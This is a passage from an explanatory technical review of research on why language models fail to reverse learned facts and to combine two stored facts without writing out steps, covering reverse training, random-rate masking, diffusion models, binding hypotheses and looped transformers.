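However, the argument assumes that predicting a name before "Pfeiffer" is roughly equivalent to predicting one after it, as Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge. The quantity p(x₁ | x₂) concerns a word that comes before Pfeiffer, as in "[blank]'s mother is Pfeiffer". A reverse query, such as "Pfeiffer's son is [blank]", puts the missing name after hers.

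### Reversing the text in chunks

The simplest way to train a second order is to add a backward copy of every text, but this causes a problem when names have several tokens. Reversing a sentence about Tom Cruise's mother word by word makes it start with "Pfeiffer Lee Mary" and end with "Cruise Tom". The model learns to predict "Cruise" from the mother's name and then "Tom" from "Cruise". But a normal answer starts with "Tom", and neither copy trains the model to predict "Tom" from the mother's name alone. To train that prediction, the added copy needs to swap the two names while keeping the word order within each.

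Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, compared several ways of making the backward copy. One used software to find names and kept them intact while reversing the other words. Another cut the text into random chunks, up to a maximum length, and reversed the order of the chunks. They tested these methods on pairs of artificial names. The models learned every pair in the forward direction and half of the pairs in reverse, and the test covered the missing reversals:

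| Training text | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With copy reversed word by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| With copy that keeps names intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With chunks of up to two tokens | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| With chunks of up to five tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Word-by-word reversal worked for two-word names, possibly because the model could learn to put a short name back in order. But in a similar task with two-token names, Kitouni and colleagues found that token-by-token reversal left reverse accuracy at 0%. In both studies, keeping names intact solved the problem.

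Golovneva and colleagues also used the synthetic biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li. When the model had to name a person from all six attributes, training with word-by-word reversal produced 0.0% accuracy on full names but 99.3% on last names alone. Keeping names intact during reversal produced 99.0% on full names and 0.3% on last names. In each case, the model could recall the part of the name it had learned to write first, as with birth dates in the earlier experiments.

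No method of reversal raised accuracy above 0.1% when the question gave only a birth date and asked for the full name. A model with perfect memory would give the right name about half of the time, since the 100,000 people were spread over 67,200 possible dates. But the biographies began with the name, so the backward copies put it after all the attributes. The model could learn to predict the name from the combination of attributes without connecting it to the date alone.

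The method also worked on pretrained models. When Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on facts about invented celebrities, reverse accuracy on name-first facts rose from 0% to 89.7% with names kept intact and to 99.0% with random chunks. For description-first facts, the model had to produce a whole description, and only random chunks helped much, raising accuracy from 4% to 70%. The marking was more lenient than in the original celebrity experiment, since an answer was correct if the target appeared anywhere in the first 64 tokens.

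Results were more modest when the researchers used reversal in pretraining. They trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of ordinary text and another on one trillion tokens in both directions. Most of the second model's backward text was reversed word by word, with names kept intact in 5% of it. Given the name of a real celebrity's parent and ten attempts to name the celebrity, the second model succeeded 10.4% of the time and the first 3.9%. The second model's average score on standard benchmarks was slightly lower, at 47.6 compared with 49.4.

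### Hiding a random share of the text

Masked prediction, in which a model fills in hidden tokens from the visible ones, can train a model to predict text in many orders without reversing the text. BERT, a widely used model from 2018, learned this way, with 15% of tokens selected for prediction. Such models often failed when tested on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, and Kitouni and colleagues offer two reasons.

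A fixed masking rate rarely hides a whole name. If each token has a 15% chance of being hidden, all five tokens of a five-token name disappear together about once in 13,000 times. Usually some of the name remains visible, and the model can guess the rest from that part instead of from the other entity in the fact. A model trained with 85% of the text visible is also poorly prepared to write a long answer, because it has to start with none of the answer visible. A higher fixed rate hides more names completely but also hides more of the text needed to predict them.

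Kitouni and colleagues therefore drew a new masking rate for each text, anywhere between 0% and 100%. Averaged over these rates, all five tokens of the name disappear together one time in six. For two tokens, the training objective becomes

$$\tfrac12\big[\log p(x_1) + \log p(x_2 \mid x_1)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\log p(x_2) + \log p(x_1 \mid x_2)\big].$$

Each bracket is one of the two factorizations. Hiding both tokens trains the model to predict each without context, while hiding one trains it to predict that token from the other. In a longer text, hiding tokens at random rates eventually produces every split into visible context and hidden target. The two brackets will agree if the model fits both perfectly to the same data, but the objective doesn't directly force them to.

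The researchers compared this objective with next-token training and fixed-rate masking on three tasks:

| Task and direction | Left to right | Fixed-rate masking | Random-rate masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key to value | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Value to key | 0% | 22% | 100% |
| Name to birth date | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| Birth date to name | 0% | 8% | 68% |
| WikiReversal, forward | 14% | 3.4% | 11% |
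| WikiReversal, reverse | 4.3% | 2.7% | 7.9% |

The key-value task used artificial pairs of two-token sequences with no tokens in common. The biographies described 10,000 invented people, and random-rate masking recovered many of their names from a birth date alone, which Golovneva and colleagues had failed to do. A likely reason is that random masking sometimes hides the name and most of the attributes but leaves the date visible, so the model has to learn from the date. The smaller number of people may also have helped. Learning was slow, and reverse accuracy was still rising long after forward accuracy reached 100%.

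A further test checked whether the models had learned to swap any two names. The training text linked three entities in a chain, A to B to C, so a question about B had a different answer in each direction. A model trained on text with the entities reversed, but with nothing to mark the reversal, gave the wrong neighbour 44% of the time. A model trained with random-rate masking answered perfectly in both directions.

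WikiReversal is closer to ordinary use. It pairs real Wikipedia passages with questions in both directions, such as where Agostino Magliani was born and who was born in Laurino. Compared with next-token training, random-rate masking nearly doubled reverse accuracy, from a low base, but had lower forward accuracy. Mistral 7B, a pretrained model fine-tuned on the same data, scored 21% forward and 5.2% in reverse. Its reverse accuracy had been about the same at the start of fine-tuning, so it probably learned few reversals from the passages.

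In another version of WikiReversal, random-rate masking reached 66% forward and 46% in reverse, compared with 28% and 6.2% for next-token training. But the researchers chose this version's held-out questions separately for each direction, so the training set would have contained the matching forward question and its answer for most of the reverse test questions. The 46% shows that the model could reverse a fact from a short question-and-answer pair, but the 7.9% is a better estimate of how well it reversed facts from the passages.

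The models in the comparison differed in architecture as well as objective. The left-to-right models used the GPT-2 design, the fixed-rate models used BERT's, and the random-rate models had an encoder, which reads the visible text, and a decoder, which predicts the rest. To check whether architecture explained the difference in results, Kitouni and colleagues trained the encoder-decoder with each objective. They report "consistent results" but give no figures. They also found that random-rate masking helped on a path-star graph supplied in the prompt.

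### Why filling a gap can help with the reverse question

Masked diffusion models are full-size language models trained with random-rate masking. They generate text by filling in a row of masks over several steps. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with eight billion parameters, and reported that it beat GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse. That comparison can't isolate the effect of masking, because the two models also had different training data.

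*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* includes a better-matched comparison. The researchers fine-tuned two diffusion models and three left-to-right models on facts in one order, then tested the other order. The table gives reverse accuracy on real parents and children, in each training order, and on T-REx, a collection of facts about many kinds of entity:

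| Model | Trained parent to child | Trained child to parent | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen-3.5, a newer model designed for reasoning, answered at least 99% of the forward queries in these three tests. Some reverse answers could have come from pretraining, since the families are real. But in LLaDA, the probability of the correct reverse answer rose steadily during fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data contained only the forward order.

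The theory addresses the gap in the factorization argument. Masking the forward statement "A is B" can produce "[blank] is B", which trains the model to recover A from B. That doesn't guarantee the model can complete "B is [blank]", where B comes before the blank instead of after it.

In a transformer with one attention layer, B adds the following amount to the score of A at the masked position:

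$$\alpha\,Y_{A,B}.$$

Here α is the share of attention that the masked position gives to B, and *Y* is a matrix that combines several of the model's weights. The entry of *Y* for A and B measures how strongly seeing B supports the answer A. Training the model to fill in "[blank] is B" raises that entry. In the Cruise example, the entry links Pfeiffer back to Cruise, which next-token training doesn't do.

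Many current language models use a token's position to set how much attention it gets, but not to change the information it passes on. The same entry of *Y* therefore applies whether B comes before or after the gap. The masked position still has to attend to B when B is on the other side. For RoPE, the most common way of encoding relative position, the researchers prove that attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average, under assumptions they call an idealisation. For ALiBi, an alternative that adds a term based only on distance, the correlation is perfect.

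They tested this by training one-layer models on pairs of letters such as "d" and "D", with the lowercase letter always first and zeros filling the remaining places. In sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 99.8% with ALiBi and 43.1% with RoPE. It was only 11.5% with a method that adds position information to each token's vector, which makes the stored link depend partly on where B appears. A left-to-right model scored 0%. The differences follow the order the theory predicts.

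These sequences contained no relation words, so the model only had to learn which letters belonged together. The theory doesn't explain how a model learns that "son" is an inverse of "mother", or how it avoids reversing a statement when the reverse is false. The proofs also cover only one layer. In LLaDA and Dream, the researchers found the expected correlations in attention, and training on the forward and reverse facts changed the weights in similar directions. But these findings don't establish that the same mechanism produced the answers.

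### Reversals that diffusion models still miss

Other tests of LLaDA gave less encouraging results. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, continued its pretraining on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then fine-tuned it to answer "A's parent is whom?" They also ran the experiment with companies and their chief executives. In the table, A is the child or the company, and B is the parent or the chief executive:

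| Question | Parent and child | Company and chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| "Who is A's parent?" / "Who is A's ceo?" | 92.00% | 83.74% |
| "Whose child is A?" / "Whose company is A?" | 24.45% | 77.78% |
| "Who is B's child?" / "What is B's company?" | 46.73% | 0.29% |
| "Whose parent is B?" / "What is B ceo of?" | 24.92% | 0.35% |

In the family results, the model had trouble with unfamiliar wording as well as with order. It did worse on "Whose child is A?", a forward query that names the child and asks for the parent, than on the reverse query "Who is B's child?" The company results are a much clearer case of the reversal curse, because rewording the forward question lowered the score by only about six points, while the model failed almost completely on both reverse questions.

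He and colleagues attribute the failures to the model breaking up names while filling in masks, training data that favours one direction, and too few examples that connect a relation with its inverse. Fine-tuning probably made the second problem worse. The researchers hid only the answers, so 50 passes over the data trained the model to predict B from A but never A from B.

Their remedy masks a whole name whenever masking selects any part of it. It also adds 200 pairs in both orders and 200 examples that state a fact and leave its inverse relation for the model to fill in. Accuracy on "Who is B's child?" rose from 46.73% to 49.83%, and on "What is B's company?" from 0.29% to 2.89%. These percentages fit a test on all the training pairs, in which case the gains would be about 47 families and 44 companies. Both are smaller than the 200 pairs the model saw in both orders, so the gains are weak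 evidence that it learned to reverse facts in general.

### What has to be predicted

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked more closely at which part of masked training fixes reversal. They trained BERT-style models with ordinary masked prediction. For Gemma-3 4B, which still writes from left to right, they used a method proposed by Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) in *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*. This method puts a masked copy of a passage before the complete passage and trains the model to predict the complete one. For the fact "A is B", the model might read "[blank] is B" and then have to write "A is B", so it has already seen B when it predicts A.

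Many of the other facts in the training data appeared in both directions, but the facts used for testing appeared in only one. The table gives reverse accuracy on those facts. For the simple relations, both methods used small models trained from scratch:

| Test | Masked prediction | Masked copy before the passage | First entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
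| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the last column, Coda-Forno and colleagues hid other tokens during training but never the first entity, A. The BERT-style models could still attend to text on both sides of a gap, but they did not learn the reverse fact without being trained to predict A. For masked prediction on the simple relations, the model succeeded consistently only when training hid both entities, not just A.

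The same rule applied to forward recall. When the researchers never hid B during training, the model couldn't complete "A is [blank]", even though it had seen B in every training example and used it to predict something else.

These results also show that a fixed masking rate can work. BERT-Large reached 86.4% on the celebrities with the standard 15% rate, while Kitouni and colleagues' fixed-rate models did badly. BERT-Large was already pretrained, so it didn't have to learn language and facts from the same small dataset.

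A model could pass a reversal test just by learning that two names belong together. Coda-Forno and colleagues checked for this by trying to elicit a false statement. They took models that had been trained on "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had passed the reversal test, and prompted them with "glon are more dangerous than". The models never answered "femp", so they had learned when the second name should lead to the first, as well as which names belonged together.

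### One record or two

To find out whether the two directions shared a representation, the researchers compared activations inside the feed-forward blocks. For each fact, they recorded the activations at the position where the model produces the answer: B for the forward query and A for the reverse. They then measured the cosine distance between the two vectors,

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u^{\top}v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

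which is zero when the vectors point the same way and one when they are at right angles. If a model had a common representation of the fact, its forward and reverse activations should be closer to each other than to those of unrelated facts. Averaged over 20 facts, the forward and reverse activations were far apart under both training methods.

Two distant vectors could still be connected by a regular step. In some word vectors, for example, the step from "man" to "king" is similar to the step from "woman" to "queen". Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore calculated

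$$\Delta_{\text{reverse}} = h(\text{fact}) - h(\text{its reverse}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{other}} = h(\text{fact}) - h(\text{another fact}),$$

where *h* is the vector of activations, and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of difference apart. Accuracy near 50% would mean that the probe could find nothing distinctive about the step from a fact to its reverse.

In the models trained with a masked copy, the probe couldn't distinguish this step from a step to an unrelated fact. In those trained with masked prediction, it mainly confused reversals with other facts about the same first entity. The researchers conclude that both methods probably create separate entries for the two directions. They caution that the probe detects only linear structure, so the entries could still be linked in a consistent nonlinear way.

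The two measurements gave conflicting results about how the models organise these entries. The distances suggested that facts about the same entity clustered more strongly under the masked-copy method, but the researchers concluded from the probe that they clustered more strongly under masked prediction.

The tests could also miss some linear links. The activations for a forward query must lead to Pfeiffer and those for the reverse query to Cruise, so they would probably differ even if the same weights supplied both answers. The probe tests for a step from forward to reverse vector that is similar across facts. If a model used the same rotation to turn every forward vector into its reverse, the link would be linear, but the steps could point in many directions. For similar reasons, both tests could miss the bilinear structure that Kim and colleagues found in their family models.

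The experiments on prediction targets provide firmer evidence because they changed the training and measured the answers. They establish that each direction needs its own training signal, but not that the model stores the two directions separately. The one-layer theory of diffusion models describes a case where it does. In that theory, the shared entry is used for both "[blank] is B" and "B is [blank]", which recover A from B. Recovering B from A uses a different entry of the same matrix. Masked training fills both entries because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B.

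Kitouni and colleagues, by contrast, saw signs of a more unified structure. They plotted the entity vectors from the three-entity task along the two directions in which they varied most. For the next-token model, the vectors fell into disconnected groups, with no obvious symmetry among entities that never appeared in reverse during training. For the model trained with random-rate masking, they formed a more regular pattern that looked much the same for training and test examples, apart from a shift.

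This doesn't directly contradict the evidence for separate entries. The plots show vectors for entities, while Coda-Forno and colleagues compared activations for facts. A model could arrange its entities neatly and still need two links to connect them. The plots also show only two dimensions. Kitouni and colleagues did not measure how regular the pattern was or test whether disturbing it would affect the model's reverse answers.

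## One entity represented differently as subject and as object

Masked training fixes reversal by training the model on each direction separately. A person who learns that Alice's husband is Bob can also say who Bob's wife is, because they know it's the same Bob in both cases. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that transformers fail at this because they don't connect Bob as an object with Bob as a subject.

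The binding problem is the question in neuroscience and cognitive science of how a brain combines separate pieces of information into one thing. Someone who sees a red square and a blue circle has to register the colours, the shapes, and which colour belongs to which shape. In a language model, the pieces are the tokens of an entity's name, the vector the model computes when it reads the name, and the vector it computes when it is about to write the name.

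### Two proposed causes

The first proposed cause is inconsistency, meaning that a model represents an entity one way when reading it and another when predicting it. A geometric example shows why this could prevent reversal. Suppose a model represents people as points on a circle and has learned from many couples that "husband" means a quarter turn anticlockwise and "wife" a quarter turn clockwise. It now learns that Alice's husband is Bob. To fit the rule, training moves the two points until Bob is a quarter turn anticlockwise from Alice, say with Alice at (1, 0) and Bob at (0, 1). Nobody has trained the model to name Bob's wife, but a clockwise quarter turn from (0, 1) leads to (1, 0), which is Alice.

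This works only if the model uses the same point for Bob when predicting his name and when reading it. If it predicts Bob at (0, 1) but reads his name as (0, −1), the forward fact is still correct. But the reverse query starts from (0, −1), so the clockwise turn leads to (−1, 0), opposite Alice on the circle. Training on the forward fact corrected the point the model predicts for Bob but did not change the point it uses when reading his name.

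Representing an entity consistently is not enough to let a model reverse facts, though. The simplest model in the one-way-weights theory of Zhu and colleagues uses the same vector for a token as input and as output, yet it can't reverse a new fact. Its vectors are fixed, so training has to store each fact as a separate link. In the circle example, training stores the fact by moving the entities, and a rule learned from other couples then applies to them. An explanation based on binding must therefore also assume that the model stores facts in a form that such a rule can use.

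The second proposed cause is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs the representation of another. Suppose a model computes a person's vector as *h* = *Wx*, where *x* counts the tokens in the name. If a training step on person A changes the weights by −η*g*x_Aᵀ, where *g* is the error signal and η the step size, it also moves person B's vector by

$$\Delta h_B = -\eta\,(x_A^{\top}x_B)\,g.$$

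For "Alice Smith" and "Bob Smith", with one token per word, the product in brackets is 1, while the product of Alice's name with itself is 2. Every correction to Alice's vector therefore moves Bob's half as far in the same direction, regardless of the facts about Bob. If each person had their own token, the product in brackets would be zero and the correction would not change Bob's vector. Real networks have many layers between a name and its representation, so even names that share no tokens can interfere with each other.

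### Entities as single concepts

In one experiment, Wang and Sun replaced each entity's name, a string of tokens, with a single abstract concept, and transformers could then learn reversal. This suggests that next-token models can apply an inverse relation to facts in their weights. If so, the difficulty lies in getting from a name to a stable concept and back.

Tidy artificial data alone can't explain that success. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a left-to-right model from scratch on artificial facts, nearly all of them in both orders, and it still failed to reverse the facts it had seen in only one order. How a model receives and predicts entities may therefore matter more than how many reversed examples it sees. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't establish this.

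Name length provides some independent support. The identity sentences that Ma and colleagues used to teach Llama reversals worked best for one-token names, and they note that Wang and Sun also found shorter names easier to reverse. A one-token name has its own vector, whereas the model has to assemble a longer name over several positions and write it out piece by piece. However, the one-token names in Ma's experiment were numbers such as "34", while the longer ones were ordinary names such as "Sophia" and "Catalina". The ordinary names had appeared in many other contexts in Llama's pretraining data, which could also have made them harder to link to new facts. Ma and colleagues leave open why shorter names worked better.

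Their recipe itself also fits the binding explanation. In their one-layer theory, the vectors for an entity and a relation simply add together. If *a* stands for Alice, *r* for "husband" and −*r* for "wife", the wife of Alice's husband is

$$a + r - r = a,$$

so a question about "the wife of Alice's husband" is the same input as a question about Alice's own name. Llama did not treat the two as equivalent, since it learned reversals only from the longer wording, which presents Bob as someone who has a wife.

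Even then, within a few training steps, the model answered nearly every question about Bob's wife with "Bob", apparently because it had first learned to copy the name that followed "wife of". This error fell to about 10% of answers in the first 200 steps and then slowly rose again. Ma and colleagues think that this copying competes with reversal and keeps accuracy well below 100%. If so, some of the remaining failures come from copying rather than from two separate representations of Bob.

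A direct test of inconsistency would compare a model's activations when it reads an entity with its activations when it predicts that entity. Coda-Forno and colleagues made a similar comparison in their masked models, which can process a fact with the answer either hidden or visible. They used the distance between the model's states in these two cases as a baseline for the smallest distance to expect between two versions of the same fact. Testing the binding hypothesis would also require checking whether facts with a smaller distance are easier to reverse, and whether reducing the distance improves reverse recall.

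### Predicting a representation

Wang and Sun tried to reduce the inconsistency by using a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of network that predicts the representation of missing content instead of the content itself. After "Alice's husband is", an ordinary language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A JEPA instead predicts a vector and compares it with the vector it computes when Bob appears in the input. Training pulls the two vectors together, so the model's predicted representation of Bob becomes more like its representation of him as input.

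This objective has an obvious loophole, because a network could make every prediction match by giving everyone the same vector. A contrastive loss closes it by also pushing the prediction away from the wrong entities. A common form is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(p^{\top}q_{\text{Bob}}/\tau)}{\sum_{v}\exp(p^{\top}q_v/\tau)},$$

where *p* is the predicted vector, *q*ᵥ is the vector for entity *v*, and τ sets how strongly the loss penalises close competitors. If all the vectors were identical, Bob would get the same share as everyone else and the loss would stay high. The network can reduce it only by bringing the prediction closer to Bob than to the alternatives.

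*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* describes this as the first design to overcome the reversal curse without specialised data augmentation or letting the model read text on both sides of a gap. Ma and colleagues also claim a first, but for a method that keeps the usual architecture and loss and changes only the training sentences. The two claims are compatible. But if new training sentences can produce reversals in an ordinary language model, Wang and Sun's result does not show that predicting representations is necessary.

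Wang and Sun then added memory layers to address entanglement, and the model generalised better. Memory layers usually hold a large table of entries and use only a few for each input. If two entities use different entries, training on one doesn't disturb the other, as with the two people who had no tokens in common in the simplified calculation. The improvement is consistent with the second proposed cause. But a memory layer can also add capacity, so a fair test of entanglement would need a comparison model with the same capacity but more overlap between entities.

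The new design changes the architecture, the training objective and the kind of output all at once. Any of these could account for the better reversals, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of storage. The contrastive loss also rewards the model for ranking the right entity above the others, which is closer to recognition than to recall. To answer in words, a system would still need to turn the predicted vector into a name, which seems to get harder as names get longer. The experiment with abstract concepts is better evidence about ordinary transformers because it kept the transformer and changed how it received the entities. But it made the entity easier both to read and to write, so it doesn't establish which of the two causes the failure.

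There is also no proof that inconsistency and entanglement cause the curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* lists Wang and Sun's study among those that describe or reduce reversal failures without formally analyzing the mechanism. In the first version of their abstract, Wang and Sun "identify" two primary causes, but in the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference, they more cautiously "hypothesize" them.

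Still, Wang and Sun train their models to predict the same Bob that they read, which is one way to require consistency between the two directions. Masked training does not attempt this. Coda-Forno and colleagues, who found separate entries for the two directions in masked models, recommend linking them through shared keys, explicit transformations or a consistency requirement. They did not examine Wang and Sun's models, so those models may also store each direction separately.

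### Chaining facts to solve arithmetic problems

The first version of the abstract also claimed that once a model could reverse facts, it could solve large arithmetic problems by chaining facts stored in its weights. According to that version, this model outperformed frontier language models that relied on facts outside their weights and wrote out their reasoning.

The method, called forward chaining, starts from what is known, derives whatever follows, and repeats until the answer appears. Reversal could help when, for example, a model has learned that Ben is three years older than Ana and that Ben is four years older than Cal. The prompt gives Ana's age as five and asks for Cal's. The model needs to work out that Ben is eight, and then that Cal is four. But both stored facts begin with Ben, whom the prompt never mentions. A model that can recall facts only in the order it learned them cannot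 get from Ana to Ben, or from Cal to Ben, except by trying one person after another.

Many other chains need no reversal. If the facts are that Ana is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cal, the model can start from Ana and follow both in the order it learned them. Even if the question gives Cal's age and asks for Ana's, the model could first trace the chain from Ana to Cal and then do the arithmetic. The benefit of reversal therefore depends on how the facts connect and whether the model can choose where to start. Trial and error takes more work in large problems, so being able to follow a link from either end should matter more as the number of stored facts grows.

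The ICLR abstract leaves out the arithmetic claim. This doesn't withdraw the claim, but it leaves the reversal experiments as the abstract's only evidence for the binding hypothesis. The abstract ends with the challenge of building models that learn to bind concepts "with less human scaffolding".

The comparison with frontier models would be weak evidence about storage in any case. It sets a network built and trained for the task against general-purpose models from 2025 that had to find the relevant facts in text and reason about them in writing. The specialised network could win because it can reverse facts, but also because of its training on the task, its architecture or where its facts are stored. Isolating the effect of reversal would require two networks with the same design and the same forward knowledge, only one of which could answer reverse queries. Both would need to be tested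 on chains like the one through Ben and on chains that run in the learned order. If reversal were responsible for the advantage, the two networks should differ on the first kind of chain and perform about equally on the second.

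## Answering two-step questions without writing out the steps

A model can also fail to combine stored facts when it learned each one in the order the question requires. To answer "Who is the spouse of the singer of 'Imagine'?", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the unstated link between the two facts. If the model first writes "The singer is John Lennon", the second step becomes an ordinary question about Lennon. In latent reasoning, the model does both lookups inside the network and answers "Yoko Ono" directly.

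Models often fail to answer two-step questions without writing out the steps, even when they know both facts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,029 two-step questions for which Llama-3 8B could answer each step separately. The model got 420 of them wrong. The older GPT-J failed on 298 of 531 such questions.

### Why the second fact has to be in a later layer

A model's layers run in a fixed order, so if it identifies Lennon at layer 15, it can find his spouse only if the link from Lennon to Ono is in layer 16 or above. If the link is only in layer 10, the model stores the fact in the right direction and can answer "Who is John Lennon's spouse?", but it can't answer the two-step question because layer 10 has already run by the time it identifies Lennon.

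*Hopping Too Late* (2024) tested this account with a method called back-patching. The researchers copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and let the network continue from there. If the model had identified Lennon too late, the layers in between could now process that information again. Patching corrected some wrong answers both at the end of the phrase describing the singer and at the end of the whole question. In the LLaMA models, it worked more often at the end of the question. In LLaMA-2 13B, most successful patches there used activations from the upper layers, and the paper concludes that patching gave the model time to complete the second step.

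Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the copied activation strengthens an existing weak signal for the answer. Back-patching shows that the network had useful information it failed to turn into an answer, but not that it failed because it ran out of layers.

### Facts that a model never combined in training

Small models trained from scratch allow a more controlled test. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. The training data also included two-step questions built from 95% of those facts, which we will call practised. The other 5%, the unpractised facts, appeared only as single facts.

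The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on new two-step questions about practised facts had reached at most 9.2%. Continuing to train it for about 50 times as long brought accuracy close to 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. When both facts were unpractised, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

Wang and colleagues traced the computation and found that the layers up to the fifth identified the bridge, while those above it did the second lookup. The upper layers therefore needed their own copy of any fact that served as a second step. With enough two-step questions, storing every fact twice takes less space than memorising each answer separately. Here it meant storing 80,000 items instead of more than 310,000. Training with weight decay favours the solution that stores less. But if a fact isn't practised in two-step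 questions, a second copy doesn't help the model fit the training data, so the model doesn't make one.

The same study found that transformers could compare entities using facts they had never seen in a comparison. This contrast fits the explanation, because comparing two people's ages doesn't require one lookup to finish before the other starts.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ran a similar test on pretrained models. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama-3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented chains. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data included the separate facts for every chain, but the two-step question for only 450 of them. For the other 243, the models could recall the facts and usually combined them when they wrote out the bridge, but they did no better than chance when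 they had to answer directly. The two models whose probabilities could be measured gave the correct city about the same probability as an answer taken from another test question.

Layer order alone can't explain a result at chance level. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the chains would be in the right order by luck. They also tried to impose the right order on Llama-3 by training its lower layers on the first facts and the next group of layers on the second facts, then training the whole network on two-step questions. The model still performed close to chance, but this staged training also weakened recall of the separate facts, which makes the result harder to interpret. Rewarding the model for representing the bridge at layer 10 did not help either.

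### Which of the two facts causes the failure

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated Wang's design but also tested questions that mixed one practised and one unpractised fact. The table gives their results, along with those of a version in which the upper and lower layers share weights:

| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Shared layers |
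|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | almost zero | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | almost zero | 84% |

In the standard model, success on a two-step question depended almost entirely on the second fact. The storage account predicts this pattern because only the second lookup has to happen in the upper layers. General inexperience with a fact doesn't predict it, since a fact that was useless as a second step usually worked as a first step.

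The researchers followed the computation with the logit lens, which converts an activation from a middle layer into token probabilities as if it had come from the last layer. Each question had three tokens, equivalent to "Imagine", "singer" and "spouse". By layer 5, the activation at "singer" pointed strongly to Lennon. Above layer 5, the activation at "spouse" shifted from the spouse relation towards the answer, Ono.

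They then replaced the layer-5 activation for Lennon with one from another fact that also had Lennon as its answer. Early in training, the substitute usually led to a wrong answer. Later, the model could use the substitute to find Ono, so the model had come to represent Lennon in much the same way whichever fact led to him. Substitutes from practised facts began to work first, as accuracy rose on questions with two practised facts. Substitutes from unpractised facts began to work later, as the model learned to use those facts as a first step.

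When the model answered a single question, by contrast, the upper layers only had to turn a result into output. Given "Lennon, spouse", the lower layers had already found Ono. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by blocking attention to Lennon in layers 6 to 8, which hardly affected accuracy on single questions but reduced it to nearly zero on two-step questions. Training on the single fact had therefore not taught the upper layers to get from Lennon to Ono.

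The researchers repaired much of the failure by training the upper layers directly on the unpractised facts. They presented each fact in the form the lower layers would supply, with one vector for the entity and another for the relation. Accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question that the model had failed, although training still included no two-step questions about those facts. This is better evidence for the storage account than back-patching is, because the intervention put specific facts in specific layers.

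Accuracy also depended on the form of the input. In another version, the upper four layers learned each fact from the ordinary input vectors of its tokens. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was unpractised. It fell from over 80% to about 6% when only the first was unpractised, a drop the researchers attribute to interference between two ways of learning the same facts. When both were unpractised, accuracy was about 4%.

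### Running the same layers twice

A recurrent-depth transformer, also called a looped transformer, applies one block of layers several times. If *f* is the block and *h*⁽ʳ⁾ is the set of activations after *r* passes,

$$h^{(r+1)} = f(h^{(r)}).$$

Once the first pass has identified Lennon, the second pass runs that result through the same weights, which store his link to Ono. The model doesn't need another copy of the fact, so looping should solve the problem if the problem is where the fact is stored.

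Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, using a four-layer block and a dataset built like Wang's. When the model ran the block once, it never combined two unpractised facts. When it ran the block twice, it learned to do so, and its accuracy levelled off after about 7,000 passes over the training data. Running the block four times cut this to about 2,000 passes. The model gained this ability only after it had memorised its training questions and then learned to answer new ones about practised facts.

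Extra computation can't explain the difference. An ordinary eight-layer transformer does as much computation as four layers run twice, and it has twice as many separate layers to store facts in. It still failed on unpractised facts, no matter how long it trained.

Kohli's study differs from Zhang's on where the ordinary model went wrong. For questions about two unpractised facts, Kohli and colleagues could read the bridge only from layer 7 onwards, compared with layer 5 for practised facts, and they suggest that it arrived too late. Zhang and colleagues found that their model could use the bridge from an unpractised fact if the second fact was practised. Zhang's model trained for 3.5 million steps, and its representations of unpractised facts became consistent only late in training, so Kohli's model may not have reached that stage. Either way, the upper layers would still lack the second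 fact.

Zhang and colleagues also tried looping, and the last column of the table above shows the results. Accuracies for shared layers were lower in their appendix, at 80% when only the first fact was unpractised and 60% when both were, perhaps because that version had fewer layers. On Wikidata facts written as natural language, the GPT-style looped model scored 79% when only the second fact was unpractised and 66% when both were. A Llama-style model scored 74% and 62%.

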